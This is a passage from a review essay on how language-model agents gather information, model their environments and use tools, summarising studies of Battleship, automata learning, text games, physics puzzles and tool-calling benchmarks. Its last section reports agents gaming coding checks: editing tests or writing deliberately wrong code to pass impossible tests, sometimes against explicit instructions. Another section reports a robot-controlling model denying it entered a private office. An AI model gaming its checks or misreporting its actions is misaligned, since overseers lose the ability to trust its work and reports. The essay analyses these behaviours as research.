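Picking the best of Llama's own questions nearly doubled how informative they were, to 0.469 bits, matching GPT-5's. Uninformative questions almost disappeared. But Llama's score hardly changed, because it still chose where to shoot and could make little use of the answers. Letting a program choose the shots helped far more, even with Llama's original, poor questions.

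Robert Hawkins, a Stanford linguist who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that the real bottleneck is the pragmatic reasoning needed to make the most of answers, not only calculating good questions. The results support his view that making use of answers is a bottleneck, but the program that chose the shots did no pragmatic reasoning and only tracked which boards were still likely.

With all three additions, Llama's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people on the same boards, and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5 at about 1% of the cost. But programs selected the questions, fired the shots and decided when to ask and when to fire, while Llama mainly suggested questions, so the result doesn't really show a small model beating a large one. The programs did not significantly help GPT-5, and the researchers think it may already do something similar internally.

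They repeated the test on *Guess Who?*, in which the player has eight yes/no questions to identify one of 100 characters and gets a single guess. GPT-4o won 62% of its games alone and 90% when programs chose both the questions and the guess. Llama's win rate rose from 30% to 72%. Better questions helped more here than in Battleship. Better questions alone raised GPT-4o's win rate to 73%, whereas a better final guess alone raised it only to 67%. A player with one guess has to be nearly certain, which may be why wasted questions do more harm than in a game with 40 shots.

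### Finding the rules of a hidden machine

A Battleship Captain knows the rules and what a board can look like. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with hidden rules. The agent has to identify a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one letter at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each letter either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state.

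A simple example is a machine that accepts a string of a's and b's only if it contains an even number of a's. The machine needs two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even, which is the accepting state. Each a switches the state, and each b leaves it unchanged. The machine accepts "abba" and rejects "ab". It also accepts the empty string, because zero is even.

The agent can ask two kinds of question:

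- In a **membership query**, it names a string and learns whether the machine accepts it.
- In an **equivalence query**, it submits a complete description of a machine. The reply either confirms that the two machines accept exactly the same strings or gives a counterexample, a string that one accepts and the other rejects. If the agent submitted a machine that accepts everything, the counterexample might be "a".

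A membership query has two possible answers, so it provides at most 1 bit of information. A counterexample can provide more, because it is one of many strings that could have been returned.

Computer scientists solved this problem long ago. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) credits the framework and its best-known algorithm, L\*, to Dana Angluin. The algorithm relies on the fact that two strings lead to the same state if adding the same ending to both never makes one acceptable and the other not. On the two-state machine it could run like this:

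1. Ask about the empty string (accepted), "a" (rejected) and "b" (accepted).
2. Conclude that "a" leads to a new state, since the machine treats it differently from the empty string. Assume for now that "b" leads back to the start.
3. Ask about "aa" (accepted) and "ab" (rejected). From the new state, then, an a seems to lead back to the start and a b seems to change nothing.
4. Every move now leads to a known state, so submit the machine. It is correct.

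That takes five membership queries and one equivalence query. L\* can also submit a wrong machine and then correct it. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) gives the example of a machine that accepts only strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, which needs four states. This machine rejects both "a" and "b", so L\* at first treats them as leading to the same state. It submits a machine that accepts "ba", which the real machine rejects. If "ba" comes back as the counterexample, L\* can try adding "a" to the end of both strings. The real machine accepts "aa" and rejects "ba", so "a" and "b" must lead to different states. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) summarizes the procedure as a loop in which the learner builds a machine, submits it and uses the counterexample to extend the table of tests, until the reply is positive.

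### How the agents did

Menaged and colleagues generated 80 random machines with two to nine states. They allowed each agent twice as many queries as the better of two algorithms, L\* and its more efficient successor TTT, needed for the same machine. Both algorithms solved every machine.

The best of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 85% of the machines with four or five states. No model solved more than 25% of those with eight or nine states, and on the ones Gemini 3.1 Pro solved, it used about 46% more queries than TTT. Three models that ran without reasoning (GPT-5.4 with its thinking turned off, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) solved no machines with four or more states. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned on only some of its turns, solved 15% of the machines with four or five states.

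The models compared also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The researchers didn't run a GPT model with reasoning on the full set because of the cost. In a trial with one machine per size band, they saw no sign that it would do much better than the reasoning models they had already tested.

L\* is a textbook algorithm, so a model might have memorised it, but Menaged and colleagues found no run in which a model asked the same sequence of questions as L\* or TTT. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to guess whole machines. When the hidden machine accepted every string with at least one b, it first submitted a machine that accepts nothing and got the counterexample "bba", then submitted one that accepts everything and got "aaa". Its third guess was right, while L\* needed six queries and TTT needed nine.

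Guessing this way makes sense when every query counts the same and a counterexample can give more than 1 bit of information. It probably works best on machines that can be described in a few words, like "contains a b". A random machine with nine states seldom has such a short description, and there the agent has to keep a careful table like the one L\* uses.

### Three kinds of failure

To find out why an agent failed, the researchers gave the answers it had collected to three older algorithms that learn only from a fixed set of examples. If none of them could find the machine, they called the run a planning failure, meaning that the agent had not gathered enough information. If at least one could, they called it a reasoning failure, because the agent had enough information but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Every model had both kinds. Most of the weaker models' failures were planning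 failures, and the proportion was smaller for the stronger models.

The distinction between the two is not strict. The older algorithms search for a small machine that fits the examples, and they can find the right one even when other machines also fit. They can also miss a machine that a better method would have found.

The agents also asked more and more questions that the researchers classed as non-informative, such as repeating a string or machine they had already submitted, or submitting a machine that an earlier answer had ruled out. After about 60 queries, even the most consistent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, asked such questions around 20% of the time. L\* and TTT never ask them. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) found something similar in a guessing game about the physical properties of objects. The value of the models' questions fell sharply after the fifth turn and approached zero, but the models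 kept asking.

Submitting a machine that the evidence has already ruled out can still be useful, because the reply may be a new counterexample. Asking about the same string twice is harder to justify. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after each step, so an agent could lose track of its plan, but it could still see every earlier question and answer.

Some agents were more inefficient than incapable. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the machines within the number of queries that the better algorithm needed, but it solved 55% within twice that number.

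### Does the model lack the goal, the calculation or the habit of looking ahead?

The Battleship instructions told the Captain to find the ships as efficiently as possible and to ask whatever question would gain the most information. Almost one in five of Llama 4 Scout's questions gained no information. The programs would have raised the score even of a model without the goal of finding ships, because they pick the square most likely to contain a ship whatever the model's goal is. The program that never asks questions scores 0.614 without any language model. The higher score with the programs therefore doesn't show that Llama had the right goal all along and lacked only the arithmetic.

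There is better evidence that the weaker models could not do the calculation. To judge a question, a Captain has to work out how it would be answered on many hypothetical boards. When GPT-4o answered questions directly, it got about a third of them wrong even with a single board that it could see.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested the calculation separately in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. Their models had to identify a fictional protein from experimental results, and the instructions included every probability they needed. After each result, the model stated how likely it now thought each candidate was, which requires no looking ahead. Without reasoning, all five models made large errors, even on a version with an exact solution. In whole runs, where they also chose the experiments, they ended up giving the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner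 did. With reasoning turned on, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner. Because its weights were the same in both cases, this tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly than the automata study, which compared different models.

A harder version had no exact solution. Models recognised that they needed to run a simulation but could not run one, and they sometimes reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner, so it had evidently known what to calculate. They conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need outside programs to update their beliefs for them, which fits with GPT-5's failure to benefit from such programs in Battleship.

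Such programs also need someone to specify the possibilities. That is easy for Battleship boards, but Yuanqi Du, a researcher in AI for chemistry, says understanding the whole space of hypotheses is the hardest part of a search (*Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better*, Scientific American).

Looking ahead seems to have mattered less in Battleship. Llama tended to ask all its questions at the start, before any misses could help it choose better ones. The timing rule spread the questions out, but this added only 0.023 to Llama's score and 0.029 to GPT-4o's. The rule looks only one turn ahead, and expected information gain also takes only the next answer into account, so the study doesn't show how much planning further ahead would have helped.

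These results don't show whether the models were pursuing the goal. Expected information gain values every fact about the board equally, but a Captain with a goal should prioritize some facts over others. An experimenter could tell the Captain that only the red ship counts and show it how much each candidate question would reveal about each ship. The Captain wouldn't have to calculate this itself, so if it kept asking about the green ship, it would be either ignoring its objective or misreading it.

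A model can also learn to ask good questions without learning much about what makes them good. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. On a puzzle about hidden circuits, its success rate rose from 0% to 93%. On a task in which it had to learn a user's taste in films, the model trained only to copy the questions gathered plenty of information but failed to turn it into a good recommendation. It improved substantially when it was also trained to write down the program's beliefs at each turn. When Li and colleagues left one type of task out of the training, little of the skill carried over to it, as one would expect if the model had learned a habit for each task and not a general way of reducing its uncertainty.

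## Succeeding at a task and knowing how it works: text games and physics puzzles

The film recommender that Li and colleagues trained showed that an agent can do one part of a task well without the knowledge that ought to come with it. Two studies from 2026 look for this gap by scoring success and knowledge separately in the same agent. In one, agents run errands in a text game and then take a quiz about the place they moved through. In the other, models solve physics puzzles and predict what their own solutions will do. Both studies conclude that success is a poor guide to knowledge, but the text-game quiz has a scoring rule that can reward an agent for having seen very little.

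### Errands in a text world

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Task2Quiz, which uses TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. The agent reads a description of the room it is in and types a command such as "open chest" or "go east". The researchers specify the rooms, doors, containers and objects in code, so they know every fact about each world, including which key fits which lock. They lock 40% of the doors or containers, make sure the game is still solvable, and add useless objects and keys as distractions.

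A typical task is to pick up a key from the floor of the canteen. One such errand takes the agent through only a small part of the world, so the researchers choose a set of errands that covers all of it:

1. List every room the agent can reach and everything it can interact with.
2. Create a candidate task for each item on the list, and have a program work out a solution. Record the rooms the solution passes through and the objects it uses. Fetching an apple from the kitchen, for example, might mean crossing the living room and the bedroom and opening a chest.
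3. Pick the task that covers the most items not yet covered, with objects and interactions counting for more than rooms.
4. Repeat until the chosen tasks cover the whole list.

This produced 224 tasks in 30 worlds. The ten easy worlds have three to five rooms each, and the ten hard ones have 16 to 20. The agent does all the tasks for a world and then takes a quiz on it, relying on its record of what happened. The 1,967 quiz questions are of five types:

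- **Location:** where is the apple?
- **Connectivity:** is there a way through from one place to another?
- **Direction:** which way does one room lie from another?
- **Matching:** which key opens this lock?
- **Property:** is the box locked, closed or open? The agent usually has to try the box to find out.

Most of these questions are about the state of the world. Only the matching questions come close to asking about the task mechanics.

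An agent that never entered the kitchen can't be expected to know that the apple is there. Each question therefore has a checkpoint, the minimum evidence an agent needs to answer it. For the apple, the checkpoint is reaching the kitchen. If the agent didn't get there while playing, the correct answer changes from "in the kitchen" to "non-answerable".

### Half the tasks, but a better quiz score

Liu and colleagues tested four models, all from 2025. These are their scores, in percent, without any added memory software:

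| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz overall | Location | Connectivity | Direction | Matching | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 | 62.52 | 51.66 | 45.68 | 43.53 | 35.93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 | 68.41 | 59.48 | 53.09 | 49.41 | 27.58 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 | 62.85 | 56.40 | 53.33 | 38.24 | 35.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 | 63.38 | 69.87 | 58.90 | 44.30 | 43.65 |

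GPT-5.1 completed 154 tasks, twice as many as the much smaller Qwen3-32B, but scored eight points lower on the quiz. The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest quiz score, and the model that completed the fewest had the highest.

GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy worlds and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz score stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that succeeding at a task is different from knowing how the environment works. In their view, task success mostly reflects how long and constrained the solutions are, while the quiz measures how well the agent has modelled its environment.

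Liu and colleagues also tested three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM, with each of the three models other than GPT-5.1. These systems store notes about what happened and retrieve the ones that seem relevant, instead of giving the model its full history. All nine pairings completed fewer tasks than the same model with its full history, and seven of the nine scored lower on the quiz. GLM-4.6, for example, completed 61% of tasks with its full history and 39% with Mem0.

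The researchers suspect that the notes leave out details that matter later. The results by question type support this. All nine pairings got worse at matching keys to locks, which depends on remembering one small fact from one moment of play, while connectivity scores rose in four of them.

### Full marks for not knowing

The prompt offers "non-answerable" as an option, and this answer counts as correct when the agent hasn't reached the checkpoint. The rule is meant to avoid penalising agents for facts they had no chance to observe, but it also gives them points for places they never visited. Leaving those questions out of the score would have avoided the penalty without awarding those points.

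Suppose two agents take a quiz of 100 questions. The first explores widely and meets the checkpoints for 80 questions. It gets 48 of these right and answers "non-answerable" to 8 of the other 20, for a score of 56. The second barely leaves its starting room and meets the checkpoints for only 30 questions. It gets 15 of these right and answers "non-answerable" to 49 of the other 70, for a score of 64. The second agent scores higher, although it knows only 15 facts about the world and the first knows 48. In a world of 20 rooms, an agent that never moved and answered "non-answerable" to everything beyond its first room would score close to 100%.

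Something like this appears to have happened in the real experiment. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues count correct answers of "non-answerable" separately from correct answers about facts. They report that on direction and connectivity questions, agents often hadn't visited the relevant places and frequently scored by giving the "non-answerable" response. On those two types of question, Qwen3-32B outscored GPT-5.1 by 13 and 18 points. On location questions, where agents had usually seen the evidence, the two models were less than a point apart.

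The memory results also fit this explanation. Qwen3-32B with A-MEM had the highest quiz score in the study, 60.29%, but completed only 18.3% of its tasks, which tied for the lowest rate. It seems unlikely that this agent knew its surroundings best.

The same rule could explain why GLM-4.6's quiz score held steady as the worlds grew. An agent that gets stuck in a 20-room world leaves many rooms unseen, so it can report fewer facts, but "non-answerable" is the correct answer to more questions. These two effects can cancel out.

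The prompt may have lowered scores further. It instructs the model to answer yes/no questions with only "yes" or "no", then to answer "non-answerable" if the context isn't enough. A model that follows the first instruction literally gets every unanswerable yes/no question wrong, even if it can detect that the context is insufficient. Some of the difference between the models might be due to which instruction they followed.

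Recognising what it doesn't know is still a useful ability for a model. It requires keeping track of where the model has been, and inventing a passage between two unvisited rooms is worse than answering that it can't tell. But knowing where the passages are is a different ability, and the two should be scored separately. A better comparison would replay one recorded game to all four models and then quiz them on it. Every model would have seen the same evidence, so none could score higher by seeing less of the game.

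There is also reason to doubt that success and knowledge are as separate in these worlds as Liu and colleagues suggest. The average length of the shortest solution rises only modestly, from 4.2 commands in the easy worlds to 5.8 in the hard ones. But these figures are for an agent that already knows where everything is. An agent that doesn't must search up to 20 rooms for the right key. Ignorance of the environment may be what makes the hard tasks hard, in which case better knowledge would produce more success.

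GPT-5.1's result is also less surprising because the quiz covers the whole game world, so an agent can do badly on it and still know everything its tasks required. For example, an agent can fetch a key from the canteen without knowing whether a chest in the bedroom is locked.

### Did the agents explore too little?

All four models did worst, or nearly worst, on hidden properties, with scores between 28% and 44%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. They argue that developers usually train agents to finish a task in few steps, so the agents don't open boxes they have no immediate use for.

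The property scores are weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. According to the appendix, the models did badly on property questions whether or not they had met the checkpoints. Unless the checkpoints are too lenient, an agent that had met one had already done the exploring that the question required, so it must have failed to notice, remember or use what it found. An agent that hadn't met the checkpoint could have earned the point by saying it didn't know, so its immediate error was overconfidence. The wording of the prompt could also be part of the problem, because the questions are about the initial state of the game, and an agent that has since unlocked a box must remember that it was locked at first.

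Other experiments provide more direct evidence. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested five models in mazes shown as pictures. Some mazes contained a switch connected to a gate, and a model had to find out what the switch did by trying it. In 38 episodes, a model reached the square with the switch but didn't make use of the switch. The models had no such trouble reaching the right place, so what they failed to do was experiment with the switch. The paper acknowledges that part of the difficulty may be visual, because models of this kind are poor at seeing fine spatial relations.

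*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) compared models with adults on a "blicket detector", a machine that responds to certain objects. Players chose which objects to test. Depending on the kind of rule, the machine needed either any one of the right objects or several at once. Some of the best models came close to people at working out the rule, but they often explored less efficiently. This matches the pattern in Battleship and the hidden automata.

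### Predicting what your own solution will do

A quiz about a whole world may cover facts the agent never needed. A stricter test would be to ask the agent about the action it has just chosen, since an agent that understands the task should have some idea of what that action will do. Allen (2026) does this in *Acting Without Knowing* with large multimodal models, which take in images as well as text.

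The models look at a simulated scene and place one object, the "tool", somewhere in it to change what happens. *Causal-PIK* (2025) describes an older set of these puzzles, called Virtual Tools, in which the player has to get a red ball into a green area. Suppose the ball is on a shelf and the green area is on the floor to its right. The player might drop a block onto the left end of the shelf to tip it, or leave a block on the floor to stop the ball from rolling too far. Once the player has placed the tool, the simulation runs and its physics determines where the ball goes.

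Allen tests three abilities on the same puzzles:

- **Planning:** the model places the tool, sees what happens and revises the placement if it didn't work.
- **Prediction:** the model predicts the consequences of the action it has proposed.
- **Transfer:** the model predicts the consequences of new actions.

An agent with a good world model should have all three. It could plan by imagining different placements, predicting where the ball would go in each case, and choosing one that gets the ball to the goal. Because these predictions depend on the physics of the scene and not on a particular placement, they should also work for placements the agent has never considered.

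The models showed no such consistency. They solved some of the puzzles, across a variety of goals, but often made inaccurate predictions about the actions that succeeded. Their predictions about new actions were partly right but less consistent than people's. How closely the three abilities were related also varied by model.

A model that proposes a placement would presumably predict that it will work, and if it always predicted success, it would be right about every puzzle it solved. A prediction test of this kind therefore has to require something more specific, such as the ball's path or final position, for a correct answer to be good evidence of what the model knows.

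### How to solve a puzzle without predicting anything

A model that gets several attempts can succeed with very little understanding of physics. If the ball lands short, the model can move the tool to the left, and if the ball then goes too far, the model can move the tool halfway back. This requires only a rough idea of which direction is better. The model doesn't have to predict where the ball will land, because the simulation shows the result of each attempt.

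The first attempt is the most informative because the model has not yet received any feedback. Researchers who use Virtual Tools partly account for this with a score that gives more weight to puzzles solved in fewer attempts.

People also use trial and error on these puzzles, but they seem to combine it with prediction. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2019) compared human players with a computer model that simulates the results of possible placements, tries a promising one and learns from what happens. MIT News reported that the model solved the puzzles at similar rates and in similar ways to people. A deep learning system with no built-in representation of objects couldn't apply what it had learned to puzzles it hadn't trained on.

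The researchers also checked whether people were learning the game's physics as they played. They compared two versions of their model, only one of which could adjust its physics, and both matched the human players about equally well. People probably already had a good enough sense of how things fall and roll, and needed the attempts mainly to find the right spot.

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) found that people applied what they knew about one problem's causal structure on their first attempt at a new problem. Language models became more efficient only after they had learned the details of the particular environment.

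### Bad physics or bad eyesight?

Models that fail physics puzzles may lack a world model, or they may not see the puzzles properly. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, tested people and models on the same 28 physics puzzles with the same number of attempts. People solved 61% on average within four attempts. The best model working from images alone solved nine puzzles, or 32%. But when Gemini 3 Pro was given a text description of where everything in the scene was, it solved 23, or 82%.

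This large effect suggests that some models have more knowledge of physics than they can apply to a picture. *Grounding Before Generalizing* found the same thing in its causal problems. With text alone, models discovered solutions at least as efficiently as people did, and adding images generally made the models perform worse.

Poor vision could produce the gap that Allen found. A model that misjudges the angle of a ramp will wrongly predict where the ball will go. Its first placement will be bad too, but it can correct the placement after seeing the result, so it may still solve the puzzle. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give the models an exact text description of each scene and repeat all three tests. If the predictions improved as much as the solutions did in the 28-puzzle study, the models' main problem would be vision.

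Newer models also seem somewhat weak at anticipating the effects of actions. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) tested 15 models on 12 kinds of question about physical tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 43 out of 100, while human experts in a separate study scored 87. Models were moderately good at recognising what must be true before an action can happen, but they struggled to predict what would change afterwards. Both kinds of question involve looking at a scene, so poor visual perception alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

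Knowing what a tool is for is much easier for these models. In *ToolDex* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each named a suitable tool for 80% of everyday jobs. The scoring was generous, since a model could name several tools and needed only one to match what a person had used. A model can also learn from text that people stir coffee with spoons, and then name the spoon without any idea of what it does to the coffee.

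### People can't always say what they know either

Someone who drives home while thinking about work may remember almost nothing of the journey, and a good tennis player may explain a serve badly, but both still have the skill. Similarly, a model that solves a puzzle and then answers a question about it wrongly might have practical knowledge that its answer doesn't reflect.

But a prediction test requires less than an explanation. The tennis player who can't describe a serve can usually tell where the ball will land. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015) describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated ball bounce around a table with obstacles and kept indicating which of two targets they thought it would hit first. Their guesses mostly fitted a model that applies Newton's laws with some random error, except when the layout of the obstacles was enough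 to determine the answer. People can make predictions like these without being able to state any law of motion, so Allen's models failed at something that human skill usually includes.

People aren't perfectly consistent, though. In *Physical problem solving* (2017), participants in a laboratory rearranged stacks of blocks, and other participants judged online whether a person would use one hand or two. The judgments correlated well with what people did (r = 0.73), but on one problem almost everybody in the laboratory used two hands, while the online participants thought one would probably be enough. Because different people acted and judged, this doesn't show that anyone was wrong about their own actions. Allen's comparison is stricter because the same model does both. The fair standard for it is how well people predict the results of their own placements, not perfect agreement.

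The objection is stronger for models whose words and actions come from partly separate processes. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026), in *Says Left, Reaches Right*, studied Galaxea G0.5, a robot model that writes a short plan and then the commands that move its arms. They edited the internal representations that indicate what the model is about to say. This switched the side in 88% of the plans that named one, but redirected none of 35 reaches. If someone asked this robot which arm it was about to use, its answer could have little to do with the movement that followed.

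A model can also give a wrong answer when it could have stated the right one. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, had five recent Claude models control a simulated robot in situations designed to bring out failures. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. An examiner who relied on its answer would have concluded that it did not know.

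The same study found a gap in the opposite direction from Allen's. The models nearly always chose well when the researchers described a situation in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they had to control the robot in the same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A written scenario states that there is a toddler and that the object is a knife, whereas a model controlling the robot has to work this out from what it sees. Good answers about a described situation therefore don't guarantee that a model will recognise the situation when it encounters it. A model may also fail to act on what it correctly knows, as some models do when they bargain.

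If a model has practical knowledge that its answers don't show, that knowledge should affect what it does. An experimenter could test this by taking a puzzle the model has solved, moving the shelf or making the ball heavier, and allowing only one attempt. A model that kept placing the tool correctly would have some grasp of how the scene works, even if it described the scene badly, and a probe might find the prediction missing from its answers in its activations. A model that needed several tries after every change would more likely have been relying on feedback.

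## Software agents with tools: doing the task or satisfying its check

In Allen's puzzles, the simulated physics determines whether a placement works, so the only way to succeed is to get the ball to its goal. For most software agents, success depends on a check that somebody wrote, such as a program that runs the agent's code or inspects a database afterwards. A check covers only what its author thought of, so an agent can sometimes pass it without doing the task. Researchers have used this to set tasks in which an agent can't both follow its instructions and pass the check. The agent's behavior is then evidence of which one it is pursuing.

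### How a tool call works

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a new kettle leaks and asks for a refund. The shop's agent has tools, which are programs that the harness can run for it. A tool call has four steps:

1. The harness puts a description of every tool into the model's input. The description gives the tool's name, what it does and its arguments, which are the details the model has to supply. The refund tool might need an order number, an item number and a payment method.
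2. The model chooses between replying to the customer and calling a tool. It doesn't know the order number yet, so it should start with the tool that looks up a customer's orders.
3. The model writes the call, and the harness checks its format before running the program. This check will catch a missing order number, but it may not catch the number of the wrong order.
4. The harness returns the result, which may be a list of orders or an error message, and the model chooses again.

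The model usually doesn't have access to the code behind a tool. Until it has called the refund tool, its only information about that tool is the description.

### Scoring the final state of a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on conversations like this one. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of tools and a policy to follow. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, each worded so that only one outcome is correct under the policy. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to talk the customer through a repair.

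When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that an agent succeeds only if the two match. For the kettle, the only correct change might be one refund to the customer's card. An agent fails if it tells the customer that the money is on its way but never calls the refund tool, or if it refunds both the kettle and the toaster.

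The comparison does not show how the agent reached the final state. If the policy forbids a refund for this kettle, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that read the policy and refused gets the same result as one that got confused and did nothing. Failures are just as hard to interpret. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstood customers among the failures these tasks reveal, and any of them could leave the same wrong entry.

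Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over all tasks. If the attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k for that task is p^k. An agent that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest has a 50% success rate, and so does an agent with an even chance on every task. The first agent's pass^8 is also 50%, but the second agent's is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

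In June 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. Much stronger models have since made these rates out of date, but the measure is still useful for diagnosis. An agent that completes a task once has the abilities the task requires, so if it fails on the next attempt, inability is a poor explanation. The simulated customer may cause some of the inconsistency, because it can word its messages differently each time and leave out something the agent needs. An experimenter could test this by starting every attempt from the same recorded, half-finished conversation.

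### Two tools that do the same job

If a model knows a tool only by its description, the wording may influence the model's choice more than it should. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) describes experiments in which models could choose between a tool with its original description and the same tool with an edited one. The edits included making the description longer, giving it a professional or casual tone, and adding that the tool "should be called whenever possible". With several edits combined, two models used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original. In a comparison across ten models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, every edit tested gave the tool an overall advantage over the original.

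The edits don't change what the tool does, so the preference must come from the wording. The models therefore depend on surface patterns, but some of the edits are better evidence of this than others. "Should be called whenever possible" is an instruction, and a model that calls the tool more often may just be following it. A longer description might reasonably suggest a better-documented tool. A change of tone is the best evidence because it adds no information about the tool.

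Choosing the attractively described tool also doesn't make the agent's results any worse. A shopper who picks the nicer box when two kettles are identical still knows what a kettle is for. A harder test would make the attractively described tool worse and let the agent see its results. An agent that understood what the tools did would switch after a few failures, while one that relied on the wording would keep calling the worse tool.

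### Coding tests that contradict the instructions

Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code on a given input and compare the output with the expected one. On an ordinary task, correct code passes the tests, so a pass can't show whether the agent was trying to write correct code or only to pass the tests. The training of Shah and colleagues' game-playing agent left the same ambiguity.

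In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated doing the task from passing its tests by making the tests wrong. In one task, the agent has to write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, these are 12 and 18, so the answer is 2. The altered test expects 3. An agent can pass it only by writing code that gives a wrong answer or by interfering with the test. The instructions forbid changing the tests and tell the agent to stop and explain if it finds a faulty one, so an agent that follows them will never pass.

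Every task has two versions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, as above. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so the same input must produce both 2 and 3. The researchers altered 103 short programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 real software bugs from another, SWE-bench. For the bugs, they discarded any altered test that the original programmers' fix could pass. Agents could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed.

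GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting bug tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-4.1 rarely passed any. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer impossible tasks than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The 76% may overstate how often GPT-5 put passing the tests above doing the task. A bug report is often vaguer than the definition of a counting function, and it may be compatible with the behaviour that the altered test requires. An agent that follows the test where the report is unclear has not abandoned its instructions. Passing the tests without breaking the instructions is harder in the conflicting version, but still possible. In one published example, one test requires an error message to contain the name of a missing attribute and the other requires the name of a property. A single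 message that mentioned both names would pass both tests.

### Repairing the test or bending the code

On the conflicting bug tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got more than 79% of their passes by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, several of which involved writing incorrect code to satisfy the tests.

Zhong and colleagues count both as cheating because the instructions forbid both. But an agent that edits a faulty test might be trying to write correct code. In one of their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a faulty test so that it required the right behaviour, and added a comment explaining why the old version was wrong. It disobeyed the instruction to leave the tests alone and report the problem, but the code was correct. Code that gives a wrong answer wherever a test requires one is much clearer evidence that an agent is trying to pass the tests rather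 than do the task.

Making the tests read-only sharply reduced Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate. This suggests the model was less inclined to write code just to satisfy the tests than to edit them, although it may also have been worse at it. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero for all the models tested, but this removes the opportunity to pursue the check and doesn't show that an agent's goal has changed.

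### Stricter instructions and a way to stop

If agents pass impossible tests because they have misunderstood what the user wants, clearer instructions should stop them. Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the conflicting short problems. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification "and pass all tests", which is contradictory when the tests are wrong. The next left out the request to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the time. The strictest told the agent to stop if a test was flawed and not to shape the code around it, which reduced GPT-5's pass rate to 1% and o3's to 33%.

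GPT-5's behavior looks like a misreading that one plain sentence could correct. Programmers often treat tests as defining what code should do, and a model trained on their work may do the same unless told otherwise. This explanation is less convincing for o3, which continued in a third of cases despite an explicit instruction to stop.

On the conflicting bug tasks, stricter wording made much less difference:

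| Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict instructions, with an option to hand the task back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | much smaller fall |
| o3 | – | 49% | 12% |

It is unlikely that the agents had overlooked the contradiction. Code that gives two different answers to the same question seldom arises by accident.

The last column points to a different cause. The strict instructions told the agent to stop, but the harness kept the session going for a fixed number of turns and reported each failure. In the final condition, the agent could end the session by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a human. GPT-5 and o3 usually did this. An agent whose main goal was to pass the tests would have had little reason to use this option, so the goal of these two models seems to have been to finish in some accepted way. Pressure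 from repeated failure reports can't explain much of the behaviour, because allowing a single submission lowered the average rate across the models only from 38% to 33%.

### Asking o3 what the user wanted

Agents also pass checks improperly on tasks that were not designed to be impossible. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *EvilGenie* (2025) defines as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. *EvilGenie* reports explicit cases on its benchmark by two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

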